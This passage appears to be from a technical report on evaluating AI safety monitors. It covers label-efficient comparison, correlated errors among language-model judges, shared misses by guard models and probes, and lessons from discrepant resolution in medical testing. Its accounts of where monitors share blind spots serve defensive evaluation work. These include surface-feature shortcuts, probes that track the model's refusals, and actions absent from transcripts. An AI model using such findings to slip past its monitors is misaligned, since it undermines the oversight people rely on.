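Kuboyama found the same effect with AUGRC, a measure that penalizes errors more when the model was confident. Across 72 comparisons on six datasets, with the cases in the same order, separate ranges required an average of 99.4% of the labels to identify the winner, while joint limits required 85.2%. Kuboyama also proved that the whole gap comes from cases where the models agree. When they disagree, exactly one model is wrong, so the best label for one is the worst for the other, and separate ranges limit the difference between the models as tightly as joint limits do.

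### What a small tolerance saves

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed an average of 121 labels per batch of 500 to find which model had the higher F1. About 54 of these were for disagreements and 67 for agreed cases. When they accepted any model within 0.01 of the higher F1, the average fell to 75, with about 20 for agreed cases. For the conventional classifiers that had done best in validation, the same change reduced the total from 93 to 40.

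These counts come from starting with whichever group of agreed cases affects the ranking more per label. In the running example, each harmful agreed-flagged transcript changes the sum S that decides the F1 ranking by 270, and each harmful agreed-clear one changes it by 30, so the team would start with the 300 agreed-flagged transcripts. Reading agreed cases in random order took more labels on average: 143 to find the exact winner and 90 with the tolerance.

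Once the team's reviewers have found that 240 of those 300 are harmful, A's F1 minus B's must be between −0.120 and 0.005. B's F1 is then certain to be within 0.01 of the better one, even though nobody has read any of the 99,000 transcripts that both monitors cleared. To be certain that B has the higher F1, the team would have to show that fewer than 1,870 of the 99,000 are harmful. Since any unread transcript might be harmful, this would take more than 97,000 labels. A random sample would need far fewer labels if the team can accept a small chance of error.

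With a tolerance of 0.01 in F1, the procedure sometimes chooses the slightly worse model. It chose the model with the lower F1 in 5% of 307,200 replays, which used different pairs and reading orders. The largest loss in F1 was 0.0093. The tolerance limits only the loss in F1, and the model with the better F1 can still miss 30 more harmful transcripts than the other.

### Rankings that use confidence

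Kuboyama's main trial had 108 comparisons on nine public datasets, including ones on spam, breast tumors and banknotes. Each compared four or eight simple classifiers that used different features of the data. On average, at least two of the classifiers disagreed on 21% of the cases. Labels for those cases were always enough to choose a classifier by accuracy but never enough to choose one by AUGRC, because in every comparison Kuboyama found two ways to label the agreed cases that gave different AUGRC winners. In another 54 comparisons, with classifiers built differently, the disagreement labels were enough to choose by AUGRC only once.

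Kuboyama calls a set of labels a certificate if it fixes the winner whatever the remaining labels are. The smallest certificate contained 56% to 57% of all labels on average. A team can't expect to label so few, because finding the smallest certificate requires knowing all the labels. The best practical reading order took about 80% of the labels, and random order took 95%. Before reading any cases, a team can sometimes tell from the predictions and confidence rankings alone that a budget is too small. A budget of 20% of the labels was certain to be too small in 96 of the 108 comparisons.

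Allowing a tolerance saved fewer labels here than it did for F1. Accepting any model within 0.005 of the best AUGRC reduced the smallest certificate to about 45% of the labels and the number needed in practice to 70%. A tolerance of 0.005 is fairly large, since scores in a related test on the same datasets averaged about 0.05.

Kuboyama also tested ten image classifiers, each with three ways of measuring its confidence. Each classifier's predictions were the same under all three measures, so there were no disagreements to label, but certifying the best measure still took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels.

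Much of this labeling is needed only for certainty. A certificate must hold even if the models' most confident shared verdicts are all wrong, which is possible but very unlikely for decent models. A team that only needs to be fairly sure which model is better can estimate the difference from a random sample, though the sample must include cases where the models agree.

### Borrowing the old model's error rates

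*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* estimated the error rates themselves, which rankings don't give, by adding the new model's gain on the disagreements to the old model's rates from an earlier validation. The models screen recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The manufacturer, Medtronic, wanted an update with higher specificity (one minus the FPR), so that it would clear more of the recordings without true episodes.

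The published results imply that, on the 307 disagreements, the new model correctly cleared about 245 more recordings than the old one. Dividing 245 by the assumed 1,657 negatives gives a gain of 14.8 percentage points. Adding that gain to the old model's assumed 72.7% gives the estimate of 87.5%.

Nobody labeled the recordings in this sample where the two methods agreed, so the researchers couldn't check the estimate directly. Instead, they had experts label all 1,372 recordings in a second sample, from different patients.

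| Sample | Specificity of old model | Specificity of new model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,302 recordings, 307 labeled | 72.7% (assumed) | 87.5% | 14.8 points |
| 1,372 recordings, all labeled | 81.4% | 88.9% | 7.5 points |

The researchers point out that 87.5% is close to 88.9%. But the old model's specificity was 8.7 points higher in the second sample than they had assumed, and the gain was 7.3 points smaller, so the two differences nearly cancel. If they had hidden the agreement labels in the second sample and used their method there, even with the correct prevalence, they would have added 7.5 points to 72.7% and estimated the new model's specificity at 80.2%, almost 9 points too low.

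The samples contained different patients, so the old model may really have done worse in the first one, leaving more room for improvement. Chance could also have contributed, because the recordings were not all independent. Each patient contributed four to six on average, and a model that misreads one recording from a patient will often misread the others. If all the recordings were independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation for such different gains.

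The old model raised 2,912 flags in the first sample, fewer than the expected 3,066. This shortfall is some further evidence, and changing any one of the three assumptions can account for it.

| Assumption to change | Assumed value | Value that fits the flags | Specificity of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 61.5% | 56.5% | 86% |
| Specificity of old model | 72.7% | 82.0% | 97% |
| Sensitivity of old model | 98.8% | 93.0% | 87.5% |

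The last correction is unlikely, since the old model's sensitivity was 99.4% in the second sample. Changing the old model's specificity to 82.0% brings it close to the second sample's 81.4%, but raises the new model's specificity to 97%, far above the second sample's 88.9%. Assuming a lower prevalence gives a more plausible specificity for the new model but leaves the old model's at 72.7%. No single correction makes the first sample match the second. The labels clearly show that the new model correctly cleared more recordings, but its specificity could be 86% or 97%, depending on which assumption was wrong.

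The published 95% interval, 83.9% to 92.0%, doesn't include 97%. It accounts for uncertainty about the prevalence but assumes the old model's rates still hold for the new patients.

The researchers also simulated what happens when the assumed prevalence is wrong. They kept it at 61.5% while varying the true value from 10% to 90%, in 10,000 simulated trials of 5,000 cases each. The intervals for both sensitivity and specificity usually contained the true rates when the true prevalence was below 61.5%, but much less often when it was above. The researchers concluded that the method works best when the assumed prevalence is too high by less than 10 percentage points.

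When the true prevalence is higher than the method assumes, the method underestimates the new model's gain in specificity because it divides by too many negatives. In the simulations, the new model's true specificity was 88.2%, 15.5 points higher than the old model's. If 80% of 5,000 cases are positive, there are 1,000 negatives, and the new model correctly clears 155 more of them than the old one. The method divides 155 by the 1,925 negatives it assumes, so it estimates a gain of only 8.1 points and a specificity of 80.8%. The simulations did not test wrong values for the old model's own rates.

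For a safety monitor, the old model's TPR would be the riskiest number to reuse. Suppose the old model, monitor A, caught 80% of harmful transcripts in an earlier validation, and the team assumes that the new batch contains 350 harmful transcripts. Monitor B caught 30 fewer of them than A, so the method estimates B's TPR at 80% − 30/350, or 71%. If the batch actually contains 600 harmful transcripts and A now catches only half of them, B's true TPR is 45%.

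Comparing the expected and actual numbers of flags exposed a problem in the heart data, but it wouldn't help here. With an FPR of 0.5%, the team's assumptions imply that A should flag about 778 transcripts. It flagged 800, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

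## Measurements of how often AI models err together

Researchers can also count shared errors directly on fully labeled data. These counts show how strongly AI models' errors tend to correlate and which kinds of pairs have small correlations, but they can't provide h00, the number of shared misses, for a new pair of monitors.

### Why raw agreement is a poor measure

Two accurate monitors agree on most cases even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of cases and they err independently, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts this expected agreement:

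expected agreement = acc(A)·acc(B) + (1 − acc(A))·(1 − acc(B))

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here acc is accuracy, and two monitors "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for monitors that err on exactly the same cases. Two invented pairs show how far it can depart from raw agreement:

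| 10,000 cases | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each monitor | 98% | 90% |
| Cases on which they agree | 9,608 | 9,200 |
| Shared errors | 4 | 600 |
| Shared errors if independent | 4 | 100 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.56 |

The monitors in the 98% pair agree more often, but only because they are usually right, while those in the 90% pair make six times as many shared errors as expected by chance.

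Goel and colleagues extend this to multiple-choice questions with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives every option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For example, if one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51, their top choices differ, but their observed agreement is 0.50. For splits of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, it is 0.02.

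For yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA reduces to error consistency, because two monitors that are both wrong about a case must have given the same verdict. As with McNemar's test, a safety team should calculate error consistency separately for harmful cases. In the running example, error consistency on the harmful transcripts is 0.16 if the monitors share 20 misses and 0.70 if they share 270.

Several studies from 2026 report the phi coefficient instead. This is the ordinary correlation between two lists, one per monitor, with a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. In the running example, phi is 0.17 with 20 shared misses and 0.70 with 270, so the two measures are nearly equal. Phi is undefined if one monitor never errs and uninformative if errors are very rare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports this problem with a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks, and concludes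 that such analysis works for weak defenses but not for strong ones.

### Language models on questions with known answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They used regression to estimate how this rate varied with the models' accuracy and origins.

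| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

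On HuggingFace, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more than accuracy to how often two models erred together, but on Helm accuracy mattered far more than the developer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings also correlated strongly from model to model. More accurate models again had more similar errors.

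Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Mistakes overlapped only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The main figures of Kim and colleagues don't apply to monitors, because two monitors that are both wrong about a case always give the same verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether models err on the same items. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average phi between two models' errors was 0.39, and pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one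 expected if their errors were independent. On a task with only two possible answers, the average phi was 0.33.

Kohli converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average phi. For nine judges and a phi of 0.39 this gives 2.2, and for two monitors with the same phi it gives 1.4. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. A third of the items were ones on which people themselves disagreed most, so some of these "errors" were probably defensible readings.

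In other measurements from 2026, models also erred together, though to different degrees. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The correlations between monitors' errors are probably lower, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

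### Shared misses of safety monitors

A few studies have counted the harmful cases that two safety monitors both miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five monitors that check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they run. One monitor was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The tests included 560 actions that a monitor should block.

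| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 29 actions (5.2%) | 6 actions (1.1%) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 7 actions (1.3%) | 8 actions (1.4%) |

The odds ratio was about 15 between the two judges' catches and about 0.9 between the rules' catches and the judge's. Other pairs followed the same pattern. When actions that a monitor referred to a human were counted as misses, the median phi was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for pairs of rules and a judge. Three of the four judges were Claude models, but the errors of the fourth, GPT-5.5, correlated significantly with those of all three.

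Yang's results somewhat overstate how well the rules perform, because 473 of the 560 actions came from two collections that developers had used to tune or extend those rules. On the other 87, the rules missed 53%, and their errors fell about midway between independence and complete overlap with the judges'.

A monitor's accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to other monitors. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

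*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that had got past the protected model's safety training. Four were guard models and two were probes. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares the model's internal vectors for a prompt with its average vectors for harmful and for harmless prompts. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the monitors each missed between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests.

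Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 shared more misses than expected if their errors were independent, but the excess was modest. The largest was 203 shared misses against an expected 180, and one pair shared 263, slightly fewer than the expected 266. Even so, no pair outperformed the best single monitor when either monitor could flag a request and the pair's combined false-positive rate was held to 1%.

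These monitors' errors may look more correlated on ordinary traffic, even though the excess here is small. Karne's 344 requests are all difficult, and monitors that each miss most of a difficult set will share most of their misses even if chance alone decides which cases each one catches. Correlation shows up more clearly in a mix of easy and difficult cases, which is what a team's traffic contains.

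*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports even higher counts. It counts the harmful requests that a model answered and that both Latent Guard and the guard model Llama Guard 3 cleared. In one group of 750 harmful requests, there were 366 for Llama-3-8B, 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. Probably far fewer received harmful help, because a request counted as answered whenever the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. In a check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help.

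These counts don't measure correlation either, because Mishra and colleagues don't report how many of the 750 each monitor missed alone. But they show how large h00 can get. With Qwen3-8B, the two monitors shared misses on at least 76% of the group, so neither caught more than 24%.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that nine language models from several developers shared a weakness in judging whether an assistant had disclosed another customer's data. In the easiest version of the task, the leaked value was the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this mismatch was right every time. The language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and Xu detected no tendency for more capable models to do better.

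Xu doesn't report how often two models missed the same leak, but the average balanced accuracy of 60.9% gives a rough lower limit if the monitors raised almost no false alarms. A monitor with that accuracy would then miss 78% of the leaks. Two such monitors would miss at least 56% of all leaks in common, because their miss rates add up to 156%.

### Which causes of overlap a different monitor removes

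Karne's two probes show how much correlation difficult cases alone can produce. On one version of a larger set of 647 harmful requests, the probes missed 33% and 29% of the requests that the protected model refused, but 79% and 78% of those it answered. If their errors were independent within each group, they would still share about 239 misses in total, while multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 203. Replacing one probe with another kind of monitor would help only if the new monitor tended to miss different requests.

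Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the definitions of difficulty and misses. Kohli attributed only 7% of the nine judges' shortfall in accuracy to difficulty, or 14% using a finer measure of difficulty on the same data. Wrong labels can also make accurate models seem to err together. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions barely changed the models' shared errors.

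Teams that buy the second monitor from another developer usually do so to avoid errors that both monitors make because they share training data or a base model. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies still shared far more than chance would predict. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested fifteen small models and found no detectably higher error correlation within a family than between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear effect of model family on one dataset, but changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors for sabotaged code and found no detectable benefit from pairing models of different origin.

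Monitors may miss the same cases partly because they learn the same shortcut. Karne traced many of the shared misses to a surface feature of the text that both the protected model and the monitors treated as a sign of harm. Reading the model's internal vectors instead of the text didn't help, because the vectors varied with the same feature. But after Karne fine-tuned one guard model on examples in which the feature no longer predicted the label, it caught 89% of the requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24%.

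A probe can also inherit errors from the model it monitors. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading harm from a model's internal vectors, in 15 models. Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests using the vectors at the end of the request, and 44% using those just before the reply. The models' own refusals stopped 32%, at the same rate of false alarms. But the later vectors largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a monitor that uses them tends to clear requests the model is willing to answer. Llama Guard 3 doesn't use the monitored model's vectors, so it avoids this cause of error.

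Monitors given the same written policy or instructions can all miss whatever those instructions leave out. When Xu told the language models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field, their average balanced accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. Adding that sentence to the instructions cost almost nothing, whereas buying a monitor from another developer and giving it the old instructions would have left most of the gap in place.

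Changing the monitor doesn't help if the input lacks the necessary information. In another version of Xu's test, the leaked value was just as plausible as the customer's own, so a monitor that saw only the conversation could only guess. Asking the models to imagine what the assistant would have said without the other customer's data left them at 50%. Running the assistant a second time without that data and giving the models a rule for comparing the two replies raised this to 90%. For the same reason, two transcript monitors will both miss an action that never appears in the transcript, even if different developers built them.

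### Pairs with different weaknesses

Some evidence suggests that AI models can fail on quite different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from three families on 6,000 prompts. At least one model replied harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful reply from only one model, and 18 drew one from all seven.

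These figures are compatible with strong correlation, although they look like evidence for independence. The seven models gave 1,535 harmful replies in total, on 509 different prompts. If each model had failed at its own rate on randomly chosen prompts, those replies would have fallen on more than 1,200 different prompts, even if only the half labeled malicious could cause a failure. The chance of all seven failing on the same prompt even once would also have been tiny. Some of the overlap was within a family, since on 43 prompts all three Gemma models failed and no others did. These were failures to refuse, not monitors' verdicts, but they show that errors can be both individual and heavily correlated.

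Pairing a person with a model is a more promising way to get different weaknesses. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that doctors and language models fail for different reasons. Tired doctors make more mistakes, for example, while reordering the facts of a case can change a model's diagnosis. They cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written medical cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other.

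But they don't recommend assuming independence even here. Mammogram lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. In a 1980s experiment that Amoei and colleagues recount, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Errors can also become correlated after deployment if one party sees the other's answer. In one trial, a model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. If a team shows one monitor's verdict to the other monitor or to the team's reviewers, the errors could become correlated in the same way.

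Assuming independence is therefore a poor default for two language-model monitors, even from different developers. In the running example, an odds ratio of 15, like that between Yang's two judges, would mean about 114 shared misses instead of the 7.5 expected under independence. Independence is more plausible for a language model paired with rules or another monitor that works very differently, but Yang's results support it mainly on the kind of traffic for which developers had tuned the rules. None of these measurements included attackers who adapted to both monitors, and such attackers would look for cases that both miss.

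Showing that a particular pair errs independently takes many labels. Amoei and colleagues give an example in which a doctor errs on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.71%. They require evidence that the true rate of shared errors is at most 1.2 times that 0.71%. Even a pair with independent errors would pass this test only 3% of the time with 1,000 labeled cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000. To test whether two monitors miss harmful cases independently, at similar error rates, a safety team would need that many harmful cases. The reviewers in the running example have found 330.

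## Errors in adjudication: the record of medical testing and of safety labels

In the 1990s, many medical laboratories checked only the cases on which two tests disagreed, and often drew conclusions that these checks couldn't support. They were evaluating nucleic acid amplification tests, which detect an infection by copying the microbe's genetic material. For chlamydia, they usually compared the new tests with culture, which means growing the bacteria from a swab. Culture rarely gives false positives but misses many infections. When a new test found an infection that culture had missed, the comparison counted it as a false positive. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which errors in the standard make a test's sensitivity appear to be 67% when it is actually 98%.

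Laboratories tried to correct for this with discrepant resolution, also called discrepant analysis. They ran the new test and culture on every specimen, used a third test (the resolver) where the two disagreed, and changed the culture result if the resolver contradicted it. They assumed the results were correct where the two tests agreed, and calculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the revised results. Some laboratories used the resolver only on specimens that were positive on the new test and negative by culture. According to CDC's *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), most evaluators of tests for these two infections used discrepant analysis.

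Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates are too high even if the resolver is perfect. This is because counting every agreed case as correct sets h11 to n11 and h00 to zero in the table of verdicts, and those values maximize both tests' sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, a team that did this would count all 300 agreed-flagged transcripts as harmful and all 99,000 agreed-clear ones as benign, and would calculate a TPR of 360/390, or 92%, for A and 85% for B. If the monitors share 60 false alarms and 270 misses, the true figures are 50% and 45%.

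Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that trusting culture alone could produce more bias. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) compared the two approaches in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* and found that discrepant analysis had a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than that of culture. But they also found that the sensitivity estimate depends critically on whether culture ever gives false positives. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn also defended the method in the *Lancet* that year.

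An invented example shows how much the original test's false positives can distort a sensitivity estimate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have an infection. Culture detects 400, and the new test detects 450, including 90 of the 100 that culture missed. A perfect resolver checks only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative by culture. If culture gives no false positives, the new test's estimated sensitivity is 450/490, or 92%, close to the true 90%. But if culture gives false positives for 0.5% of the uninfected people, about 48 healthy people count as infected. The new test is correctly negative for them, but nobody retests them, so they stay in the count and the estimate falls to 450/538, or 84%.

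The method's bias can therefore go either way when laboratories resolve only one kind of disagreement. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that the share of abnormal specimens affects its size, particularly for sensitivity when that share is low. The share of harmful cases is usually low for safety monitors too. Hawkins and colleagues argued that resolving the disagreements always raises the estimates, but that the higher figures may be either closer to the truth or further from it.

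### The FDA's example of 220 patients

In guidance from 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised test manufacturers against discrepant resolution. In its worked example, 220 patients take both a new test and an imperfect older one. A reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis, establishes each patient's true condition.

| New test | Older test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
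|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A laboratory that resolved only the nine disagreements would learn which patients in the two middle rows had the condition. It would conclude that the new test had detected 45 of 46 people with the condition. In fact, the test detected 44 of 51.

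| New test | Older test taken as the truth | After resolving disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

In this example, resolution brings the specificity closer to its true value and moves the sensitivity further from it, so both sides of the 1990s debate could cite it. Resolution also distorts the difference in sensitivity between the two tests much less than it distorts each sensitivity. The revised table would give the older test a sensitivity of 41/46, or 89.1%, when the true figure is 40/51, or 78.4%. Both tests' sensitivities appear about 11 points too high, but the gap between them is 8.7 points in the revised table, close to the true gap of 7.8.

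The ratio of their errors changes much more when the patients on whom they agree are included. On the nine disagreements, the new test is wrong once and the older test eight times. Both are also wrong about seven patients on whom they agree, so the new test makes 8 errors in total and the older test makes 15. The older test therefore makes eight times as many errors on the disagreements but slightly less than twice as many overall.

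The FDA points out that even resolving the disagreements by coin toss would improve the new test's apparent results. Before resolution, the new test agrees with the standard on 211 of the 220 patients, or 95.9%. If the toss goes to the new test, the laboratory changes the standard to match it; otherwise the standard stays the same. On average, this turns 4.5 of the nine disagreements into agreements and raises the apparent agreement to 98.0%. The tosses can't lower the figure, because the laboratory never retests patients on whom the tests agree.

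AI teams can make the same mistake when they clean up a benchmark. If they reread only the cases where a new monitor disagrees with the label, and correct the label whenever the monitor was right, the monitor's score can only rise. Wrong labels that match the monitor's verdicts stay in the benchmark.

The new test is right about eight of the disagreements and the older test about one, so the new test gives exactly seven more correct results, or 3.2% of the 220 patients, whatever the truth about the other 211. The FDA therefore goes too far when it says that resolving disagreements with a reference standard can show which test is right more often, "but you cannot quantify how much more." The disagreements alone don't determine the size of the differences in sensitivity and specificity, or the ratio of the error rates. The FDA is more careful in an appendix to the guidance, where it says only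 that the "relative magnitude" of the difference is unknown, and adds that knowing the prevalence would be enough to estimate it. With 51 people known to have the condition, the difference in sensitivity is indeed 4/51. But the older test could still miss anywhere from 1.09 to 1.67 times as many of them as the new one, depending on how many both tests missed.

The FDA's main recommendation is sound, however. The agency knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a reference standard, and it advised manufacturers to also resolve at least some of the cases where the tests agreed. If there was no reference standard, it recommended reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

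These terms would be useful for AI teams that treat an old monitor's verdicts as the truth. In the running example, B flags 300 of the 800 transcripts that A flags, so its positive percent agreement with A is 37.5%. That is a poor measure of how much harm B catches. If the monitors share 60 false alarms and 20 misses, B's TPR is 77%. Agreement also depends on prevalence. When the FDA quadrupled the number of patients without the condition and kept everything else the same, the new test's positive percent agreement fell from 90.9% to 76.8%, though neither test had become less accurate.

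Some later studies follow the FDA's advice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes follow-up tests on discrepant specimens but doesn't use them to recalculate the panel's performance. Other studies still report revised figures. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, DNA sequencing confirmed the Xpert result for only 3 of the 11 urine samples on which two chlamydia tests disagreed. The study nevertheless gives Xpert a sensitivity of 100% on urine after discrepant resolution. Any infections that both tests missed would not have lowered that figure.

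### When reviewers label cases wrongly

So far the reviewers have always been right about the disagreements. If they sometimes make mistakes, even the claims that need only disagreement labels become uncertain. Suppose two monitors are equally good at catching harm, so that A alone catches 30 harmful transcripts and B alone catches another 30. A also raises more false alarms, with 440 benign transcripts among its A-only cases compared with 170 among the B-only ones. If reviewers mislabel 5% of transcripts of both kinds, the apparent catches are

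A: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 440 = 50.5

B: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 170 = 37

A seems to catch more harm only because it flags more benign transcripts, some of which the reviewers mistake for harmful ones. Let f be the share of benign disagreements that reviewers label harmful, and m the share of harmful ones that they label benign. Then, on average,

apparent lead of A = (1 − m − f)·(h10 − h01) + f·(n10 − n01)

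Overlooking harm (m) shrinks the measured lead but doesn't favor either monitor. Labeling benign transcripts as harmful (f) favors whichever monitor flags more transcripts. Setting the thresholds so that both monitors flag the same number of transcripts removes this bias, because n10 then equals n01.

In the running example, reviewers labeled 60 A-only and 30 B-only transcripts harmful. The table shows what the true numbers would be, on average, if some of those labels were wrong, assuming reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on harmful and benign transcripts.

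| Labels that are wrong | Harmful, A-only | Harmful, B-only | True lead of A | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| 2% | 52 | 27 | 25 | 11 |
| 5% | 39 | 22 | 17 | 17 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | None caught |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, A's entire lead in catches could come from the reviewers' mistakes. The same mistakes affect the comparison of false alarms much less, since correcting them would only raise A's extra false alarms from 270 to 300. When most disagreements are benign, a small error rate among them can produce many false catches.

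A significance test doesn't protect against this, because McNemar's test assumes the labels are correct. The split of 50.5 to 37 is not significant, but with three times as much traffic, the same error rate would give a p-value of about 0.01 even though the two monitors catch the same amount of harm. As the FDA notes about bias in general, adding subjects does not reduce it.

### How accurate safety labels are

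A 5% error rate is not an extreme assumption for safety data, since METR expects a similar share of its "presumed benign" labels to be wrong. But METR's estimate doesn't measure how often two reviewers of the same transcript agree, which probably depends heavily on the policy and the transcript's length.

Benchmarks can also make labeling look easier than it is. Requiring two experts to agree, as AutoMonitor-Bench did for one category, reduces wrong labels but may also remove ambiguous cases that occur in real traffic. Medical researchers call this kind of problem spectrum bias, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

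Whether disagreements are harder to label than other cases depends on why the monitors disagree. If a transcript is close to the boundary of the written policy, small differences between the monitors can lead to different verdicts, and reviewers will probably find it hard to label too. But monitors also disagree because one of them has a blind spot, and these cases can be easy for people. In Xu's test of leaked customer data, for example, language models did badly on mismatched values that a reviewer who knew what to look for could spot in seconds.

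A team can measure how hard its own cases are to label by asking a second reviewer to label some of the cases where the monitors disagree and some where they agree, without seeing the first reviewer's labels. Whenever the two reviewers differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 10% of the monitors' disagreements, their error rates on those cases average at least 5%. The true average could be higher, because the reviewers may share errors as the monitors do. If the reviewers differ on only 2% of the cases where the monitors agree, that suggests the monitors' disagreements are harder to label, and an error rate measured on ordinary cases would be too low for them.

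Reviewers will sometimes be unable to decide whether a transcript is harmful. Dropping those transcripts would remove difficult cases from the comparison. One option the FDA suggests for medical tests with unclear results is to calculate performance twice, counting these results first as positive and then as negative. Teams can treat unclear labels similarly. Suppose the reviewers in the running example were unsure about 10 A-only and 25 B-only transcripts that they had recorded as benign. Counting all 35 as harmful would reduce A's lead from 30 to 15. Counting only the 25 B-only transcripts as harmful would still leave A ahead by 5.

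### Adjudicators who depend on a monitor

The calculations above assume that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate whichever monitor flagged the transcript. This may not hold if they can see the verdicts. If reviewers trust A's flags because the team has relied on it for years, and this leads them to label an extra 5% of the 440 benign A-only transcripts as harmful, A is wrongly credited with 22 more catches. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman's classification of biases in studies of diagnostic tests includes incorporation bias, which arises when a test's own result helps determine what counts as the truth.

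The team should therefore hide the monitors' verdicts from adjudicators, whether human or model. In a diagnostic trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model was much more likely to repeat a doctor's whole list of diagnoses if it answered after the doctor.

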